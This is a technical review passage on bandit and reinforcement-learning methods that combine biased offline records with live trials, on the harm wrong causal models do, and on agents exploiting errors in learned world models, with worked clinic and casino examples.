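Cheung and Lyu prove that, even with unlimited records, an agent that starts with no bound and estimates V as it goes along cannot beat UCB without a risk of doing worse. They compare two situations with identical records, which show action 1 to be slightly better than action 2. In the first, the records are right, and action 1 is better by T^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2. In the second, action 2 is better. An algorithm that substantially improves on UCB in the first situation must try action 2 very rarely. In the second, it will then try action 2 too few times to discover that the records are wrong, and its regret will grow at least as fast as T^(1−β). UCB guarantees regret of about √T, which grows more slowly.

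Live trials reveal the bias in the records, but measuring it for an action requires an accurate average of that action's live rewards. An agent that has this average no longer needs the records for that action. To save trials, the agent must rely on prior knowledge about the bias.

An earlier algorithm, ARROW-CB, needs no bias bound, but its regret guarantee on this problem is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) or more, which is worse than UCB's. A designer who knows nothing about the bias can set V to infinity, which turns MIN-UCB into UCB.

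### Anchor-TS

Taking the lower of two numbers does not work for Thompson sampling, because its random draws are not upper limits. A draw for the best action can fall below the truth, and the lower of two draws is more likely to do so. The agent might then neglect the best action and never correct the mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, solve this with an algorithm called Anchor-TS. It scores each action by the median of three numbers:

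1. the live average
2. a draw based on live data alone
3. a "hybrid" draw based on live data and records together, shifted upwards by V × N/(n + N).

Suppose the live average is 0.60 and the live draw is 0.68. A hybrid draw of 0.63 falls between them, so it becomes the score. A hybrid draw of 0.45 is raised to 0.60, and one of 0.90 is lowered to 0.68. The records can therefore move the score only within the range between the live average and the live draw, however wrong they are. Raising low hybrid draws to the live average keeps records that underrate the best action from suppressing it.

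Up to constants, the number of times Anchor-TS chooses a worse action i is at most

max(log T/Δ² − Nᵢ × max(1 − 3ω/Δ, 0), 0) + max(log T/Δ² − N\*, 0) + 1/Δ²

where Nᵢ and N\* are the numbers of records for action i and for the best action. Multiplying by Δ gives the regret. The first term resembles the result for MIN-UCB. Li and colleagues note that their discount is not squared, but it is still the harsher one, because 1 − 3x is never larger than (1 − x)² when x is positive. At ω = Δ/3, Anchor-TS gets no guaranteed benefit from records of the worse action, while MIN-UCB still counts 44% of them. The second term is the real advantage. Records of the best action count in full, whatever their bias, as long as V is valid. This suits records from experts, who mostly choose good actions.

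The experiments used ten actions, one worth 0.8 and nine worth 0.5, with 2,000 records and 10,000 live rounds. In the biased records, the best action averaged 0.5 and the others 0.6. Anchor-TS had the lowest regret in every biased setting, ahead of MIN-UCB, UCB and Thompson sampling. The tests favour it partly because the algorithms usually received the exact size of each bias as V, which a designer would rarely know. The median also helps by itself because it reduces unnecessary exploration, and Anchor-TS beat ordinary Thompson sampling even without any records. Anchor-TS performed worse when V was large, but never worse than Thompson sampling.

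### Capping estimates with causal bounds

If the bias comes from confounding, the records can provide a limit on its size. Manski's bounds for the clinic are 0.25 to 0.75 for treating and 0.30 to 0.80 for not treating. The true reward is therefore at most 0.25 from the observed reward for treating and at most 0.30 from it for not treating, and these distances are valid values of V without guessing how severe the confounding is. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because it assumes that the old and new patients come from the same population and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

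Huang and Wu (2024), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, use such bounds more directly. Their algorithm replaces each action's upper confidence limit with

min(live limit, causal upper bound)

and otherwise works as before. If an action's causal upper bound is below the true value of the best action, the agent can rule it out without trying it. If no bound is that low, the guarantee is the same as for the ordinary algorithm. In the clinic, both upper bounds are above the value of the best action, so the caps rule out nothing. They work best for actions that were common in the records and did badly. If the doctors had left 90% of patients untreated and only 30% of those had recovered, the cap for not treating would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37.

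Huang and Wu's bounds also allow for selection bias, which arises when the reasons a case was recorded are related to its outcome. They derive bounds from a causal graph in two ways and keep the tighter lower and upper limits. The first method breaks the causal effect into factors and lets any factor that the data do not identify range from 0 to 1. The second fixes an additional variable at each of its possible values and takes the highest and lowest results.

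They simulated 30,000 cases, and about 15,000 remained after selection. The bounds contained the true reward for all 16 combinations of features tested, while estimates that ignored one or both biases were wrong. They then compared versions of LinUCB, a form of UCB that assumes rewards are linear in the features. Starting LinUCB from either biased estimate gave higher regret than starting with no estimate, and capping at the upper bounds gave the lowest. The guarantee assumes the bounds are correct, but sampling error could make an upper bound too low and rule out the best action.

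### Data fusion in the casino

In the greedy casino, hidden factors influence both a gambler's inclination and the payout. The agent can get a third kind of evidence by going against its own inclination. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) extends the casino to four machines. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 20% of the time, and people assigned to machines at random win 40%. Whichever machine a gambler is inclined to play, one of the other three pays out 60% of the time.

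The equation that gave the missing payouts for two machines still connects the three kinds of data when there are four. For machine x, with i for the machine a gambler is inclined to play,

E[Y_x] = Σ E[Y_x | i] P(i)

The left side of the equation comes from the randomised trial. On the right, the term in which i equals x comes from watching other gamblers, and the remaining terms are counterfactual. The first machine pays 0.20 to gamblers inclined towards it and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 to the other three groups. All four groups are equally common, so the machine's average payout in the trial is 0.40. An agent that has learned the first three figures can work out the fourth as 4 × 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.60, without playing that combination of machine and inclination.

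The agent therefore has three estimates of each counterfactual payout: its own results for that combination, the solution of the equation above, and a comparison with other machines played under the same inclination. It weights each estimate e by the inverse of its variance σ²:

combined estimate = Σ (e/σ²) / Σ (1/σ²)

This is the standard way to minimize error when combining independent, unbiased estimates. An estimate gets more weight as it draws on more data. However, the three estimates share data, and the method only approximates their variances. The fourth payout above depends on three learned figures, so if their errors are independent, its variance is at least the sum of their variances. The method uses the average of those variances instead, which gives this estimate at least three times the weight its variance justifies.

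The approximation still had lower regret than causal Thompson sampling, which uses the observational records but not the randomised trial. Over 3,000 plays, averaged across 1,000 runs, its regret was 42.2, compared with 65.0. In a second game, it was 36.9, compared with 64.7. The method does not need to observe the confounders, but like causal Thompson sampling, it needs a readable inclination and records from comparable gamblers. The weighting does not test whether the gamblers are comparable.

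### Deconfounded optimistic value iteration

For problems with many steps, deconfounded optimistic value iteration (DOVI) corrects both rewards and next states for confounding. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, by Wang, Yang and Wang, assumes that the records include enough of the confounder for back-door adjustment, although the agent cannot see any of the confounder when acting. It also assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features φ(s, a, u), where u is the recorded part of the confounder.

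Live data do not include u, so DOVI replaces the features with their average over u, written ψ(s, a). It then fits one set of weights w to both kinds of data by minimising

Σ over live steps [target − w·ψ(s, a)]² + Σ over records [target − w·φ(s, a, u)]² + ‖w‖²

where the target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. For a single month in the clinic, φ could have four entries, one for each combination of action and severity. A treated severe patient in the records has φ = (1, 0, 0, 0). A treated live patient, whose severity is unknown, has ψ = (½, ½, 0, 0). The weights (0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7) fit both, since they predict 0.4 for the first patient and 0.65 for the second. The designer needs to know how common each value of u is in each state, because ψ depends on it.

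DOVI adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated value, based on how much another trial would reduce the remaining uncertainty about w. Informative records shrink the bonus before the agent has acted at all. With d features, H steps per episode and T live steps in total, the regret is at most of order

Δ_H × √(d³H³T)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Δ_H measures how much live experience adds to what the agent could already learn from the adjusted records. If K live episodes and n recorded ones are spread evenly over the features, Δ_H is proportional to

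√log(1 + K/(n + d))

With four features and 1,000 live episodes, 1,000 recorded episodes reduce this factor to 35% of its value without records, and 10,000 reduce it to 13%. For large n, the factor is roughly proportional to √(K/n), so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many records. For n = K², Wang and colleagues state a rate of n^(−1/2), but their formula gives a slower rate of n^(−1/4).

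An extension, DOVI+, handles confounders that are missing from the records. It requires a recorded intermediate variable that carries the whole effect of the action and that the confounder does not directly influence. In a clinic, this might be the level of a drug in the blood. Using front-door adjustment, the method first estimates how the action changes the intermediate variable, then how that variable changes the outcome.

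Both versions depend on identifying the effects of actions, which gives them a lasting advantage over purely online learning. Wang and colleagues contrast them with an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Bareinboim that only bounds those effects. The earlier algorithm needs weaker assumptions, but its regret approaches that of purely online learning as T grows.

### One model for both kinds of data

In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) fit a single model with a hidden state z to the records and the live data together, instead of choosing a weight. The parts of the model that describe how z changes and what the agent observes are the same for both sources, but the rule for choosing actions differs. In the records, actions may depend on z, while in the live data they depend only on what the agent has seen. Training maximises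 the probability of all the data under the model, so each source's influence depends on how much data it has and how closely that data constrains the shared parts.

One example is a door with two buttons. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind agent should press A, which works 60% of the time. The agent watches someone who can see the colours and presses A 90% of the time when the light is red and 40% when it is green. Among the recorded presses, A opens the door 77% of the time and B 80%, so the wrong button has the higher raw average.

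The confounded records still put bounds on how often each button works. In 54% of all cases the person pressed A and the door opened, and in 30% they pressed B, so A must work between 54% and 84% of the time. For B, the range is 24% to 94%. Suppose the agent now presses each button ten times and, by chance, each opens the door five times. The live data alone would give both buttons the same estimate. With unlimited records, the joint model raises its estimate for A to at least 54%, which is higher than its estimate for B.

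This is the same kind of bound as Manski's, but the agent never has to calculate it. Gasse and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that first extract bounds and then treat them as exact, because the joint model accounts for uncertainty in the records. The formal guarantee weakens over longer sequences because the bound's width is 1 minus the probability that the recorded agent took the whole sequence of actions. If it took each action with probability 0.7, the width is 0.30 for one step and 0.97 for ten.

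The researchers tested the method on the door and on a standard problem in which an agent has to avoid a tiger behind one of two doors, with 512 recorded episodes for each. The joint model became accurate with fewer live episodes than a model trained only on live data or one that pooled both sources as if neither were confounded. It also did at least as well as the alternatives in further tests where the recorded agent was perfect, always wrong, random or strongly biased. Both problems are small, and fitting hidden-state models is much harder in large ones.

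### Which methods fall back safely

Only Ye and colleagues' method and DOVI require records of the confounder, and for DOVI a part of it can be enough. The others replace this requirement with different knowledge:

| Method | What it needs | If the records are no help |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual plays (Ye and colleagues) | Records of all confounders | Can do worse than online learning if a confounder is missing |
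| MIN-UCB | A valid bias bound V | Same guarantee as UCB |
| Anchor-TS | A valid bias bound V | Same order of regret as Thompson sampling |
| Causal caps (Huang and Wu) | Valid causal bounds, from a correct graph | Same guarantee as the uncapped algorithm |
| Casino data fusion | A readable inclination and comparable gamblers | No general guarantee |
| DOVI | Records of enough of the confounder for back-door adjustment | Same order of regret as online learning |
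| DOVI+ | A suitable intermediate variable | Same order of regret as online learning |
| Joint model (Gasse and colleagues) | At least as many hidden states as the real process | Live data dominate in the long run |

These fallbacks hold only while the requirement in the middle column is met. If V is too small, MIN-UCB's pooled limit for the best action can fall below the action's true value, and the agent may then stop trying it. DOVI has a similar weakness if the recorded part of the confounder is not enough to adjust for it. Its exploration bonus shrinks as the number of records grows, even if they are biased, so a large set of badly adjusted records can discourage the trials that would expose the error.

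## What a wrong causal model does to the signal

A wrong causal model can mislead an agent even when the data are good, because the correction introduces the error. This differs from the problem with confounded records, which mislead an agent because the data are bad.

### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Suppose a clinic assigns a treatment by coin toss, so nothing is confounded. A week later, a blood test shows whether each patient has a recovery marker. Treatment raises the chance of the marker from 0.3 to 0.7. The reward is 0.2, plus 0.5 if the marker is present, so the averages are

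treated: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55

untreated: 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35

The true effect is 0.20, and the raw records show it without correction. If the designer mistakes the marker for a confounder and adjusts for it, the formula compares treated and untreated patients who have the same marker result. Because the treatment works only through the marker, both groups earn 0.7 with the marker and 0.2 without it, and the estimated effect is zero.

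Back-door adjustment rules out any variable that the action affects, but this rule is easy to break when the records don't show whether a test came before or after treatment. Choosing variables by predictive accuracy also makes this mistake more likely. In this example, the marker predicts the reward perfectly and treatment adds nothing to the prediction, so an algorithm that selects the best predictors would keep the marker and drop the treatment.

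A small side effect is enough to turn this into a wrong decision. If treatment also directly lowers the reward by 0.02, its true effect is 0.18, but the adjusted estimate is −0.02 and the agent treats nobody. In a blended target, the observed rewards now keep the ranking correct unless λ, the weight on the causal estimate, exceeds 0.9.

Adjusting for a common effect can create an association. Suppose that a drug does nothing, that half of the cases are severe, and that 20% of severe patients and 70% of mild ones recover. The clinic again assigns treatment by coin toss, so the recovery rate is 45% with or without the drug. All treated patients attend a follow-up appointment, but only severe untreated patients do. Among those who attend, 45% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recover, so the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 25 percentage points. The path treatment → attendance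 ← severity → recovery carries an association only when the analysis selects patients by attendance or adjusts for it.

### Trusting a false independence

Used properly, a marker can speed up learning. If every treatment affects the reward only through the marker, an agent can learn the average reward with and without the marker once, and apply it to all treatments. An algorithm called C-UCB (causal UCB) does this. It gives each action the score

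score(a) = Σ P(z | a) × (upper limit on the average reward when the marker is z)

where the sum runs over the marker's possible values z, and the designer supplies the probabilities P(z | a). With |A| actions and |Z| marker values, its regret over T rounds is of order √(|Z|T), while that of ordinary UCB is of order √(|A|T), leaving out logarithmic factors. The saving is large when many actions share a few marker values.

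*Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* (Bilodeau, Wang and Roy, 2022) proves that C-UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T if some actions also affect the reward directly, even when the algorithm is given the exact P(z | a).

Suppose the treatment above has no side effect, and call it the old drug. A new drug produces the marker only 30% of the time but adds 0.3 to the reward directly. Its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the old drug. C-UCB pools the rewards of both drugs and finds that patients with the marker do better. It therefore settles on the old drug, which produces the marker more often, and loses 0.10 per patient, or about 1,000 over 10,000 patients. Ordinary UCB compares each drug's own average and finds the better one. The agent collected all the data itself, so nothing is confounded, and C-UCB's loss comes entirely from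 its false assumption that the drugs affect the reward only through the marker.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose an algorithm that tests the assumption as it learns. HAC-UCB (hypothesis-tested adaptive causal UCB) works as follows:

1. It spends about 5√T rounds trying all actions equally often. If the supplied marker probabilities are too far from the observed frequencies, it uses the frequencies instead.
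2. Before each later round, it calculates two upper limits for every action, one from that action's own rewards and one from the marker.
3. As long as the two limits agree to within a set margin for every action, it plays C-UCB's choice.
4. The first time they disagree by more than that, it switches to ordinary UCB for good.

If the assumption holds and the supplied probabilities are accurate enough, the regret is of order √(|Z|T), as for C-UCB. Otherwise, it is at most of order √(|A||Z|) × T^(3/4), which is worse than UCB's guarantee but still grows more slowly than T. Part of the margin shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so the test can miss an error of that size, and the agent then loses a little reward in every round.

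The simulations had 20 actions and two marker values. When the assumption held, HAC-UCB and C-UCB had almost identical regret, much lower than UCB's. The test suited HAC-UCB and C-UCB because 19 of the actions were identical, so what the agent learned from one of them also applied to the others. When the assumption failed, C-UCB's regret grew linearly over 5,000 rounds. HAC-UCB switched in time to avoid linear regret but still did worse than UCB.

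### The price of hedging

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can match UCB's guarantee when the assumption is false and still benefit from the assumption when it is true. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, work out the exact trade-off. Let R₁ be the guaranteed regret when the assumption holds and R₂ the guarantee when it may not. Up to constants, any algorithm with a useful R₂ must satisfy

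R₁ × R₂ ≥ |A|T

With 100 actions, four marker values and a million rounds, the guarantees are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Regret if the assumption holds | Regret if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C-UCB | 2,000 | proportional to T |
| HAC-UCB | 2,000 | 630,000 |
| Dynamic balancing | 2,000 | 50,000 |

Dynamic balancing runs C-UCB and UCB side by side. Each has a claimed limit on its regret, and dynamic balancing gives the next round to the one with the lower claimed regret so far. If an algorithm's rewards fall too far below what its limit allows, dynamic balancing suspends it but can bring it back later. HAC-UCB does worse because it relies on C-UCB alone until the test fails. A designer can also tune dynamic balancing for a compromise, such as a regret of 5,000 if the assumption holds and 20,000 if it fails. A designer who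 insists on 10,000 if the assumption fails also gets 10,000 if it holds, so the causal model brings no gain.

These benefits also require accurate marker probabilities. Liu and colleagues show that an algorithm with no prior knowledge of these probabilities cannot improve on UCB's worst-case rate, even when the assumption holds. Errors of order 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, are small enough to preserve the gain. For a million rounds, that means an error of about 0.001, which requires on the order of a million old records per action.

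### Errors that build up along a causal path

A model that is usually right can fail for a few rounds, for example because of measurement errors. *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models* (Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) studies this in linear structural causal models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The agent knows the graph but has to learn the weights, and it acts by changing the weights of variables it chooses.

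A cause's effect on the reward is the product of the weights along each path from the cause to the reward, summed over all paths, so errors in the weights compound. In a chain of three links, overestimating each weight by 10% overestimates the effect by 33%, since 1.1³ = 1.331.

Suppose the model deviates in C of T rounds. An earlier algorithm, LinSEM-UCB, remains reliable only if its margins of error grow in proportion to C. Its regret bound then contains C^L × √T, where L is the number of links in the longest path. This term grows more slowly than T only if C is below T^(1/(2L)), which is about 6.8 for 100,000 rounds and three links. Yan and colleagues conclude that six deviating rounds in 100,000 are enough to produce linear regret. However, the calculation shows only that the guarantee becomes useless at about that point.

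Their own algorithm, Robust-LCB, estimates the weights by a regression that limits the influence of each observation. It gives less weight to observations with unusual inputs, which would otherwise pull hardest on the estimate, and reduces all weights when the designer expects more deviations. The formula uses only the inputs and C, so the algorithm limits the harm from bad observations without having to identify them. In a follow-up, *Improved Bound for Robust Causal Bandits with Linear Models* (Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), the regret is at most of order

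d^(L − 1/2) × (√T + C)

where d is the largest number of direct causes of any variable. C is now added to √T instead of being raised to the power L. With 100,000 rounds, about 316 deviations leave the growth rate unchanged. Long paths are still costly because L remains in the exponent of d.

The simulations ran for 40,000 rounds, with the deviations placed at the start and designed to make a wrong action look best. LinSEM-UCB and ordinary UCB began to fail at C = 15 and came close to the worst possible regret at C = 200, while Robust-LCB's regret rose slowly. With almost no deviations, the other two did slightly better than Robust-LCB. UCB failed even though it uses no causal model, so these tests support robust estimation more than they count against causal models. Robust-LCB needs an upper limit on C in advance, and it does not cover permanent changes.

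### When the agent can change the predictor

A variable can predict the reward well until the agent learns to manipulate it. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a toy problem in which a dog decides whether to wear a coat on its walk. It earns 8 points for sun without a coat, 4 for rain with a coat, and −8 for either mismatch. High air pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog cannot see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can wait for a new reading, or press a button that sets the next reading to high. Either action loses it 1 point. In the main experiment, the pressure is random in each period.

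After a genuine high reading, the weather is sunny 82% of the time, so going out without a coat earns 5.1 on average. After a button press, the reading contains no information about the weather, and going out without a coat earns 0. The best policy is to wait for a genuine high reading, which earns about 4.1 after accounting for the wait. Pressing the button whenever the reading is low earns about 2.1.

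Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and the actor-critic method A2C, ten times each. DQN learned to press the button in every run, while A2C always learned to wait. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, neither algorithm pressed the button.

DQN estimates the value of a button press from the value of the state that follows, a high reading. Genuine and forced high readings look the same to it, so both get the same value. As long as that value exceeds a low reading's, pressing looks better than waiting, because a press always produces a high reading and waiting does so only half the time. Ashton suggests that DQN fails because its memory mixes both kinds of reading and because it learns about policies other than the one it is following. Another likely reason is that A2C's default settings credit an action with the rewards of the next few steps, so a wet walk counts directly against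 the button press that led to it. Adding the previous action to the state would let DQN distinguish the two kinds of reading. A causal model with a mistaken arrow from the barometer to the weather would lead to the same useless press.

### When a policy finds the model's mistakes

An agent can exploit a model's errors just by searching for high estimates, because the search also finds overestimates. A more thorough search can make the error worse, even if the model is right on average. Suppose every action is worth 0.5 and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest estimate is then overrated by 0.15 on average if the agent compares 10 actions, and by 0.32 if it compares 1,000.

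*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large, continuous set of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem does not quantify how much the agent loses, and the two policies may differ very little in value. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version of exploitability that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which the model is safe.

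Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate errors in the predicted reward from errors in the predicted next state. For a policy that always takes the same action, their limit on the error in the return is

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r × ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f)]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state. L_r and L_f measure how strongly the reward and the next state respond to a change in the current state. With γ = 0.9 and both L_r and L_f equal to 1, an error of 0.01 can change the return by 0.1 if it is in the reward and by 0.9 if it is in the next state. The limit held in all 525 numerical tests, though it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error. Timor and colleagues also prove that zero-mean noise in the predicted reward averages out over many simulated episodes, but a systematic error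 may not.

In robotics, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, measured what happens when training relies less on doubtful predictions. Their world model generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and a second model scores how unreliable each clip is. It learned to do this from generated clips paired with recordings of the same actions. The reward for a clip becomes

(1 − αH) × R

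where R is the original reward, H is the unreliability score and α sets the strength of the penalty. On simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48.7% before this training, 56.8% and 60.9% with two other world-model methods, and 63.7% with the penalty. The lead of 2.8 points over the better alternative is modest, because Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks and ran that alternative without its usual updates to the world model. In tests on a real robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the alternative and 27 for the original policy.

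Exploitation doesn't always cancel the benefit of training inside a model. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) found that policies trained in learned world models consistently beat the policy they started from, but not policies trained in the original simulator. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on one simulated control task. It attributes this to the agent planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which leaves less time for errors to build up.

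### Checks before and during training

The most direct check is to hold back some interventions from training and see whether the model predicts their results. In the original clinic, where treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.20 but the records show −0.10, a trial with 50 treated and 50 untreated patients would measure the effect with a standard error of about 0.10, which is enough to tell the two figures apart. Detecting an error of 0.05 with the same confidence would take about 36 times as many patients. A trial tests only averages, so it cannot confirm what would have happened to a particular patient.

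The held-back interventions should include actions that the new policy favours. *Rollback* (2026) replayed eight failed robot attempts five times each in a world model, and its reward model reported no successes. This is reassuring about false successes on old actions, but a policy trained against the model may find new actions that produce them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits, and describes a method that feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise recommends fresh real data, independent physical tests, and care over the length of simulated episodes and uncertain predictions.

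A second check is to compare estimators that rely on different assumptions, as HAC-UCB does when it estimates each action's value both directly and through the marker. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement is convincing only if the estimators could have failed in different ways. On the clinic's confounded records, raw averages, importance sampling and doubly robust estimation all give an effect of −0.10, because all three ignore severity. Agreement at +0.20 between an estimate based on the drug supply and one based on the pair of severity notes would be better evidence, because they rely on different assumptions.

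Sensitivity analysis can test a doubtful arrow in the graph as well as the assumed strength of hidden confounding. In the example of the marker and the small side effect, treatment is worth 0.18 if the marker is a result of treatment and −0.02 if it is a confounder. The decision therefore depends on whether the blood test came before or after treatment, which the clinic's staff may know.
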